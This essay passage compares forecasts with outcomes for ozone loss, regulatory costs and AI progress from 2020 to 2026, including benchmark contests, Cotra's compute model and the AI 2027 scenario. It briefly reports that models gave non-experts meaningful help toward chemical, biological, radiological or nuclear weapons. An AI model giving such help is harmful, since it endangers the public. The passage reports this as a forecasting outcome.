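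These swings greatly changed the predicted harm. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the Academy's prediction that each 1% of ozone lost would cause 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases of skin cancer. At that rate, the 1979 estimate of ozone loss implied about 200,000 to 500,000 extra cases, and the 1984 estimate 24,000 to 120,000. A British government report called such estimates doubtful in 1979, the same year that, according to Jacobs, the Academy was doubling its own.

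American agencies acted before estimates of ozone loss had stabilized. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, the Academy's 1976 report supported Molina and Rowland's theory but advised the government to postpone regulation. The government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 anyway, while most European countries and Japan were more cautious about regulating them. In April 1980, when the estimated loss was at its highest, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced plans to freeze all CFC production. It didn't carry them out, and they became harder to defend as the estimates fell.

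In an industry paper from about 1981, held in the archive of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), CFC makers forecast no significant change in ozone until after 2000. They cited three statistical studies of the 1970s, one of them by the manufacturer DuPont. The studies had found rises in ozone of 0.8 to 1.7%, all too small to distinguish from no change.

### The hole over Antarctica

In October 1984, eight months after the Academy published its lowest estimate, a British team led by Joe Farman detected a 40% springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. The team published the finding in May 1985, and NASA's satellite data soon confirmed it.

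The models had predicted that the ozone layer would thin slowly over many decades. They missed the hole because they included only reactions between gases, and more accurate measurements of how fast those reactions run would not have revealed it. In the dark Antarctic winter, the stratosphere gets cold enough for thin clouds to form. The harmless chlorine compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release chlorine again. When the sun returns in September, it splits the chlorine into single atoms, which destroy much of the ozone within weeks. The chemist Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986.

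The Academy forecast these percentages on the assumption that the world would go on releasing CFCs, so nobody can check them directly. But by about 2000 global ozone had fallen by roughly 3%, even though rich countries had stopped making CFCs by 1996. This suggests that the 1984 estimate of 2 to 4% was too low, and it contradicts the industry's forecast. The 1979 estimate may have been too high or too low.

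Extending past trends would have failed too, because the ozone measurements of the 1970s showed no reliable decline to extend. The cost of solar panels, by contrast, had been falling for decades before anyone forecast it. The only warning of ozone loss came from a theory of how it would happen. Molina and Rowland were right about the cause and the direction, but neither they nor the Academy could reliably predict how much ozone would be lost, or where.

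### A treaty with adjustable targets

Negotiators concluded the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

Halving CFC releases would not have stopped CFCs from building up in the air. For example, if the world's releases add 5% a year to the amount of a CFC in the air and natural processes remove 1%, halving the releases still leaves the amount growing by 1.5% a year.

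The Montreal Protocol required its members to review its targets at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. One panel covers the science of ozone, another the effects of ozone loss, and a third the available technology and its cost. Many people on the technology panel came from companies that were replacing CFCs, so they knew which substitutes worked.

Members can change the treaty's rules in two ways. They can tighten the schedule for a gas already on the list by voting for an "adjustment", which binds all members after six months without new ratification. Adding a new gas takes an "amendment", which binds only the countries that ratify it.

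| Year | What the members knew | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | The hole existed, but its cause was in dispute | Halve CFCs by the end of the 1990s |
| 1990 | Chlorine caused the hole, and ozone was also thinning elsewhere | End CFCs by 2000 |
| 1992 | Losses outside the polar regions extended into spring and summer | End CFCs by 1996 |

These dates applied to richer countries. Poorer ones had until 2010, and a fund set up in 1990 paid for much of their conversion.

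The adjustments tightened the Montreal Protocol's rules, whereas new evidence about recombinant DNA led officials to relax theirs. The first version of the rules was wrong in both cases, but the people in charge had arranged to revise it.

### What replacing CFCs cost

In May 1986, before the treaty, the RAND Corporation estimated the cost of limiting CFCs. The EPA made its own estimate in August 1988, after the treaty. Both forecast the marginal cost, which is the cost of avoiding one more kilogram of CFCs after users have made the cheaper cuts.

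Economists can check this against prices. The EPA issued a shrinking number of tradable permits to make or import CFCs, so CFCs became more expensive. If a foam maker can switch to another gas for an extra $5 per kilogram of CFC, it will switch once the price has risen by more than $5. The price rise therefore shows roughly what it cost the last user to give up a kilogram. (Congress also taxed CFCs, partly to stop manufacturers from keeping the profit from the shortage.)

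*Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) compared the predicted costs of cutting CFC use with the actual costs. RAND's estimates were much too high for CFC-11, used in foam, and CFC-12, used in refrigeration, but slightly too low for the solvent CFC-113. The EPA's estimates appear to have been too low, although the costlier of its two published scenarios was close to the actual cost of the cuts of about 50% that users had made by 1990 and 1991.

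RAND's largest errors came from missing a substitute, the refrigerant HFC-134a. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), a draft of a wider study, explains that nobody had a commercial way to make HFC-134a in 1986, but most new American car air conditioners used it from 1991. The EPA's errors came partly from the treaty's members speeding up the phase-out after 1988, which forced companies to make deep cuts before some of the cheaper technologies were ready.

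Harrington and his co-authors scored the 1986 estimate, because it had influenced the American decision to sign, and counted CFCs as a case of overestimated cost. If they had scored the 1988 estimate instead, they would have counted the forecast as accurate.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market campaign group that opposed the policy, forecast in *The High Cost Of Cool* that the phase-out would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. Checking this forecast would require separating what owners spent because of the phase-out from what they would have spent anyway, since many would soon have replaced old equipment. The prices in Hammitt's comparison cover only the marginal cost, so they can't show whether the forecast was too high.

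DuPont had less reason than most companies to resist the phase-out, because it owned patents on several promising substitutes. Harrington and colleagues cite a suggestion that DuPont saw the phase-out as a chance to gain market share.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The treaty has eliminated about 99% of the controlled substances. According to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025), the 2022 scientific assessment projects that, if countries keep their current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

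The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. In 2025 the hole averaged 18.7 million square kilometres at the height of the season, the fifth smallest since 1992, according to SciTechDaily's *This Year's Antarctic Ozone Hole Was Shockingly Small* (2025). In 2026 it averaged about 25 million, a third larger, according to Rediff's *Ozone Layer Healing* (2026). Scientists attribute the increase to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica.

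The amount of chlorine is a better guide because it doesn't depend on the year's weather. Chlorine and other ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak in 2000 to their level before the hole appeared. Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, says in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles (about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if these substances had still been at their peak.

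The original warnings were about what would happen if the world kept releasing CFCs. In 2009 Newman and other modellers calculated that if CFC use had kept growing by 3% a year, the world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. Lieberman, a critic of the treaty, argued in *Doomsday Déjà vu*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, that the threat had been "far less serious and imminent than originally stated". But he was writing more than ten years after the signing, when rich countries had already stopped making CFCs.

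That figure is also a conditional forecast that nobody can check. It has better support than a claim about how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without a treaty, because scientists have measured both the chlorine and its effect on ozone. But the same kind of model failed to predict the Antarctic hole in 1984, so the exact fraction is somewhat uncertain.

### Warming and illegal production

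HFC-134a and similar substitutes contain no chlorine, so they don't harm the ozone layer, but they trap heat. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the climate more than 1,000 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Scientists knew this by 1990, and the treaty's members knew it for about 25 years before they agreed to limit HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (Braun, 2023) reports the 2022 assessment's estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

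Switching to HFCs was still better for the climate than keeping CFCs, most of which trap far more heat per kilogram. The members' mistake was letting HFC use grow for so long afterwards.

The treaty relies on countries to report their own production, and by 2010 they were reporting almost no CFC-11. If the reports were true, the amount in the air should have kept falling steadily as natural processes removed it. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues announced that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 illegally.

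Other scientists traced about half of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the gas to make foam. Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The treaty's planners hadn't prevented the cheating, but scientists detected it within a few years by measuring the air.

### Do regulators usually overestimate costs?

People who think regulation always turns out cheaper than expected often cite RAND's error over CFCs. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) tested that belief on 28 rules, most of them from the EPA or OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. In its 1999 draft, the researchers counted an estimate as accurate if the actual cost fell within the stated range or, where the estimate was a single figure, within 25% of it.

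The agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 of the 28 rules and underestimated it for only three. But their estimates of unit cost, such as the cost per plant or per ton of pollution removed, were much more balanced. In the draft, which covered 25 rules, the EPA and OSHA overestimated the unit cost of six rules, underestimated it for six and got another six about right.

The two results differ because total cost also depends on how much a rule achieves. Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each on filters, for a total of $20 million, but only 60 plants comply, and each spends $220,000. The actual total is $13.2 million. The agency overestimated the total by about half, even though it slightly underestimated the cost per plant. Pollution also falls by only 60% of the promised amount.

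OSHA's consultant expected three steel companies to spend $91 million under the agency's 1976 rule on coke ovens, but they spent $5 million to $7 million, largely because they didn't fully comply. OSHA also overestimated the total cost of its 1972 asbestos rule, because workers had been breathing less asbestos than its consultant assumed and there was therefore less to remove.

Harrington and colleagues' draft included eight rules that used tradable permits, charges or similar incentives, and the agencies had overestimated the unit cost of seven, including the CFC rule. Companies could choose the cheapest way to comply, including ways that nobody had thought of when the agency wrote the rule. RAND's overestimate for CFCs was therefore typical of these flexible rules but not of regulation in general. The researchers worried that such rules were overrepresented in their sample, which would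 make overestimates look more common than they are.

Supporters of regulation sometimes exaggerate these savings. For the American market in sulphur dioxide permits, people have compared an industry forecast of up to $1,500 a ton with a price of about $150. Harrington and colleagues report that the fair comparison is a forecast of about $250 with a price of about $125. Railway deregulation, which was unrelated to the permits, also caused part of the fall by making low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport.

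### Bias or bad forecasting?

An agency could overestimate the cost of a rule for several reasons. Laws often require it to show that a known technology can meet the standard, so it bases its estimate on that technology even if a cheaper one is on the way. Agencies also often soften rules at the last minute without recalculating the cost. And companies complain loudly when an estimate is too low, but nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high.

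Industry's cost forecasts tend to be less accurate than regulators'. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) describes a study of 12 rules in which 11 of the forecasts, mostly from industry, were more than double the later cost. The White House budget office reviewed 40 rules and found that agencies' estimates were too high for 16, too low for 12 and about right for 12. Its data aren't independent of the earlier study by Harrington and colleagues, because it took nine of its cases from them.

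Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that frequent overestimates don't prove bias. Suppose nine rules out of ten cost $80 million each and the tenth costs $280 million, and nobody can tell in advance which one is the expensive one. The average is $100 million, so an unbiased analyst forecasts $100 million for each rule. Her forecasts are too high for nine of the ten rules, but her total for all ten is correct.

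Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost can mislead as well. If a rule is forecast to cost $100 million and is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, the forecast is unbiased, but the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. Simpson tested 18 rules and couldn't reject the hypothesis that regulators' estimates were right on average, but with so few rules the test could easily have missed a real bias. He thinks the larger problem is that the individual estimates are inaccurate.

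*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) supports him on accuracy. It examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and found that companies complied with 10 of the rules differently from how the EPA had expected. For example, the agency assumed that railways would rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives to meet a new standard, but they rebuilt only 6% of the engines. It also expected a rule on renewable fuel to save money because petrol would cost almost twice as much as ethanol, but the two prices stayed close.

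Cost estimates for public projects, by contrast, tend to be too low, as they were for the Clinch River reactor. Harrington and colleagues point out that an agency and its contractors both want a project to go ahead, so neither gains from a high estimate. Companies facing a new rule usually want to stop it, and they supply much of the regulator's cost data.

Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 studies, but only a few reported a rule's actual total cost, because nobody had collected the data needed to calculate it. They recommend that agencies decide, when they adopt a rule, how they will measure its actual cost.

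## Forecasts of AI progress, 2020 to 2026

AI forecasters have often decided beforehand how to measure the result, as Fraas and colleagues wanted regulators to do. They can do this because researchers test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. If someone forecasts that the best model will score 40% on a benchmark by the end of the year, anyone can check in January. It is much harder to check whether a model that scores 40% is useful at work, and this is the main dispute about the forecasting record.

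### The benchmark contests of 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prize money for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, which had collected the conditional forecasts about the 2020 American election.

One of the four benchmarks was MATH, a set of competition problems released by Steinhardt's group. The best model scored 6.9% on it when the contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, where they forecast 57.1% and the best model reached 68%. Models improved slightly faster than expected at recognising what happens in videos, and slightly more slowly at recognising images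 that someone had altered to fool them.

The forecasters were unlucky with MATH, because Google published the 50.3% result on the day their forecasts came due. But they had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was ambitious. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could give, but that can't be the main reason for the miss. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, which faced no such limit and gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would exceed 50% even by 2026.

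In 2022 Steinhardt began making forecasts himself. In June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his predicted range, and the best MMLU score was somewhat above the middle. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) he ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd about level, followed by the AI experts from a large 2022 tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, then Hypermind's forecasters.

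This ranking is weak evidence, since it rests on two benchmarks and Steinhardt was ranking his own forecasts along with the others. The tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he also had to use Metaculus's latest forecast in place of the outcome. But he had published his reasons in advance, so he could check those too. He had named most of the improvements that raised the scores, but he had forgotten that companies usually train larger models on more data.

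According to Open Philanthropy, forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators.

### Cotra's "biological anchors"

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the work people do. She estimated how much computation training an AGI would take and when companies could afford that much.

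Nobody knew how much computation an AGI would need, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then estimated how fast "effective compute" was growing, which depends on how much companies spend, how cheap chips get, and how much computation better algorithms save. Her central estimate for AGI was in the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews the model's accuracy. Cotra was right that AI would improve mainly through more computation, which many people doubted at the time, and her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Her largest error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when they became about 200% more efficient each year.

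Suppose an AGI needs a million times more effective compute than today's best model, and the computation that companies use grows 3.6-fold a year (the actual rate). The time this takes then depends on how fast algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency rises by 30% a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year and the million-fold increase takes nine years. If it triples each year, the increase takes less than six.

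Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study that found the computation needed to match a 2012 image recognition model had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached. Later research found that measured progress is up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Matching an old image model was an easy task, so she should have assumed faster progress for AGI.

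According to Astral Codex Ten, a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and Cotra had moved her forecast to 2040 by 2022. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for RAND, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. The 2023 median for the full automation of labour was 2116, although the two questions sound similar, and changes in wording alone can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Nobody can score these dates yet, but we can score Cotra's assumptions about the early 2020s, and most of them did well.

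### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that they went through four stages, and that the organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

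By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the results. Four of the answers concerned AI: the scores that models reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the first gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The two groups had given these outcomes the following probabilities:

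| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, these probabilities give a Brier score of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both much worse than answering 50% every time. Four questions are a small sample, and they aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all of the AI scores.

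Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. These results don't show that experts understand technology better than superforecasters do. A policy-maker who always sided with whichever group expected faster change would have done badly on hydrogen.

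Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked near the third percentile of participants.

Individual forecasters didn't beat either of two simple baselines, "no change" and trend extrapolation. Many of the questions asked about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited these baselines. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

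The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose judgement to trust about the distant future, because superforecasters and experts had disagreed widely about the chance that AI would cause human extinction, and those forecasts could not be checked for decades. If the people who were most accurate about 2024 had also given the highest (or lowest) estimates of long-run risk, that would have been some reason to believe them.

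The next forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Newer forecasts cover shorter periods and are mostly about AI itself. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, mainly followers of the newsletter *AI Digest*, forecast where AI would be a year later, and the research organisation Epoch AI helped analyse the results. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would reach various milestones. In April 2025, a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped write the scenario, scored it in *Grading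 AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

The Forecasting Research Institute also set up *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel. He later scored its forecasts and his own in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which also reports the answers to the researchers' survey. Cotra made ten forecasts in January 2026 and scored them that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), published in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

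The table puts some of these forecasts beside the earlier ones:

| Forecaster | Date | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Yearly gain from better algorithms | 30% | About 200% |
| Hypermind forecasters | 2021 | MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind forecasters | 2021 | MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Four AI outcomes by mid-2025 | 9.7% chance on average | All happened |
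| Tournament experts | 2022 | Same four outcomes | 24.6% chance on average | All happened |
| 421 survey respondents | About end of 2024 | FrontierMath (very hard maths), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| 421 survey respondents | About end of 2024 | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| 421 survey respondents | About end of 2024 | Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
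| 421 survey respondents | About end of 2024 | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| 421 survey respondents | About end of 2024 | Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a famous unsolved maths problem | About 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, not yet confirmed |
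| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Todd | August 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Cotra | January 2026 | AI solves the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | 80% chance | Happened in July |
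| Cotra | January 2026 | AI organises a wedding for 100 guests | 20% chance | Far from it in August |

### Where the forecasts went wrong

The 421 respondents did well on most benchmarks. Their worst benchmark miss was Cybench, partly because many of them thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. They missed revenue by much more. Their starting figure of $4.7 billion was several months old, and Epoch AI put revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The old figure explains only part of the miss, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year and it grew almost fivefold.

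They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. According to Epoch AI, many respondents doubted that models could come up with truly new threats, which seems to have been right. They also didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help in creating such weapons. That turned out to be wrong, and such help was enough for the higher rating.

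LEAP's experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test then had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. One lucky answer would add seven points, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a result that came five years early.

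Todd thinks he made two mistakes in his own forecasts. AI had improved faster since 2024, but he didn't know whether that would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also treated a gain of a few points as the same size whatever the starting score. A model whose score rises from 2% to 4% solves twice as many problems, and a comparable step from 10% would take it to 20%. Starting from 2%, adding two points a year gives 12% after five years, while doubling every year gives 64%.

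Doubling the previous score isn't a reliable rule either. It would have given about 14% on MATH for June 2022, close to what Hypermind's forecasters predicted and far below the actual score. It also can't work for scores above 50%, since the maximum is 100%.

The researchers' forecast about mathematics may be the largest error in the table. It covered problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions (six still open) that each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though confirming it could take several years. Todd, who had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems.

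AI researchers haven't always predicted progress too slowly. In 2016, 352 of them forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry. Asterisk's 2023 review of their forecasts, *Through a Glass Darkly*, concluded that taken together they were "just right".

Famous people have often predicted that AI would advance faster than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions, of which five had come due by September 2026. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. Among the four that failed, the scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei of Anthropic that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site covers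 predictions that attracted attention, so its 20% success rate doesn't describe forecasters in general. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that things they expect within six months usually take six to 18 months.

### Forecasts about AI forecasters

According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people who extend past trends had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time.

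AI systems have not yet clearly beaten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance, and humans took the four highest individual places. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The trend forecast looks about right and is unlikely to be off by more than a year.

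### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

Lifland and Kokotajlo measure *AI 2027* by its pace. At a pace of 100%, events arrive when the scenario says they will. At 65%, what the scenario expects in 12 months takes about a year and a half. Their estimates have changed as more results came in:

| Date of estimate | Source | Pace compared with the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Lifland and Kokotajlo | About 65% |
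| July 2026 | Lifland and Kokotajlo, preliminary update | About 75% |
| October 2026 | Todd, citing the AI Futures Project | 70 to 90% |

If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid takeoff to superintelligence that it places in 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expect companies' computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which they think would delay the takeoff by about another year unless AI speeds up the research itself.

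Their numbers are in a public spreadsheet, so anyone can check them, but the result depends on how they combine the predictions. In February, grouping similar predictions gave 58 to 66%, while counting each one separately gave an average of 75% and a median of 84%. They chose the lower figure, which is less flattering to them.

The forecasters benefit more from another scoring choice, which is to compare progress with their forecasting model instead of the graph published in the scenario. That graph showed "time horizons" and contained an error. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The research organisation METR measures it on a set of software tasks. Progress has run at 104% of the pace that a central run of the forecasting model implies, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph. A strict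 scorer would use the graph, because that is what readers saw in 2025.

The scenario greatly overestimated how quickly AI would improve at repairing software and how quickly OpenAI's valuation would grow. The valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted. The scenario underestimated revenue slightly at first and by more later. Todd notes that it predicted the leading company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most of its descriptions of 2025 were about right, such as AI agents that could order a meal but struggled to find regular users.

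### Benchmarks and real work

In October 2026 Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had been furthest off, while AI experts had been closer but had still expected progress to be too slow. For example, most LEAP participants expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

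A month later, the technology writer Ramez Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, even after he adjusted the figure upwards to allow for vague or impossible requests. At Google the figure was about nine minutes. Forecasts that convert benchmark results into time horizons gave horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's, and the horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too long.

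Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers choosing tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, while real research is messier. But part of the gap comes from the unit of measurement. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, the gap of 33 falls to about three, which would take fewer than two doublings of a model's time horizon to close. The same correction leaves the *AI 2027* forecast about ten times too long.

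That correction can't explain why, according to Naam, the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. Researchers may have given the models harder jobs as they came to trust them, which would make the success rate on jobs of a given length rise more slowly than the models improved. A few months of figures from one company can't show whether this happened, and companies choose which figures to publish.

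Todd and Naam mostly evaluate different forecasts. Todd asks whether people correctly predicted benchmark scores and revenue, and he is right that their predictions were usually too low. Naam asks whether a benchmark score shows how much of a researcher's job AI can do. He has good evidence that it shows much less than the graphs suggest, even if his largest multiples overstate the gap. *AI 2027* was fairly accurate on METR's scale but badly wrong if readers took that scale to measure real work, so both can be right about it.

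Neither account fully explains revenue, because customers don't pay for benchmark scores. Forecasters underestimated revenue even though real tasks were hard for AI, which suggests that a tool that reliably handles 16-minute jobs can be worth a lot of money. But Todd agrees that, as he and most other forecasters expected, AI hasn't had large effects on employment and economic output.

People deciding when to act on a danger from AI can use benchmarks to forecast hacking ability, because the tests resemble breaking into a real system. They shouldn't rely on benchmarks alone to forecast AI automating its own development, since the best data from inside AI companies points to much slower progress.

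### Do people who favour oversight forecast better?

Neither the tournament's published comparison nor the analysis of the 2025 survey groups forecasters by their views on oversight. The closest evidence is about people's beliefs on risk and on how soon powerful AI will arrive.

In the tournament, accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the others. In the 2025 survey, half of the respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Respondents who expected the machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by then, but the difference could easily be chance.

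These are poor substitutes for a test of people who favour oversight. Someone may think AI is very dangerous but that governments would make it worse, and someone else may doubt that AGI is near but want strict rules because of fraud or lost jobs.

Individual forecasters' records are mixed. Cotra, who is glad that people are building an option to slow AI down, came third out of the 421 respondents. By August she thought AI was reaching her 2026 milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, though two AI models helped her with the scoring and several results were unclear. Lifland and Kokotajlo, whose scenario is largely a warning, expected faster progress than occurred, though Todd considers their scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. All four people whose predictions failed in the AI Forecast Ledger have at some time called for governments to regulate AI.

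Sceptics about fast progress don't all oppose oversight either. In July 2025 the former Google chief Eric Schmidt made an optimistic forecast about AI and mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", though it now looks much better than that. Yet Marcus had told the US Senate in 2023 that AI needed regulation. Naam, who thinks the fast forecasts mislead people, calls transparency the most basic safety policy and wants AI companies to publish more about what their models do internally.

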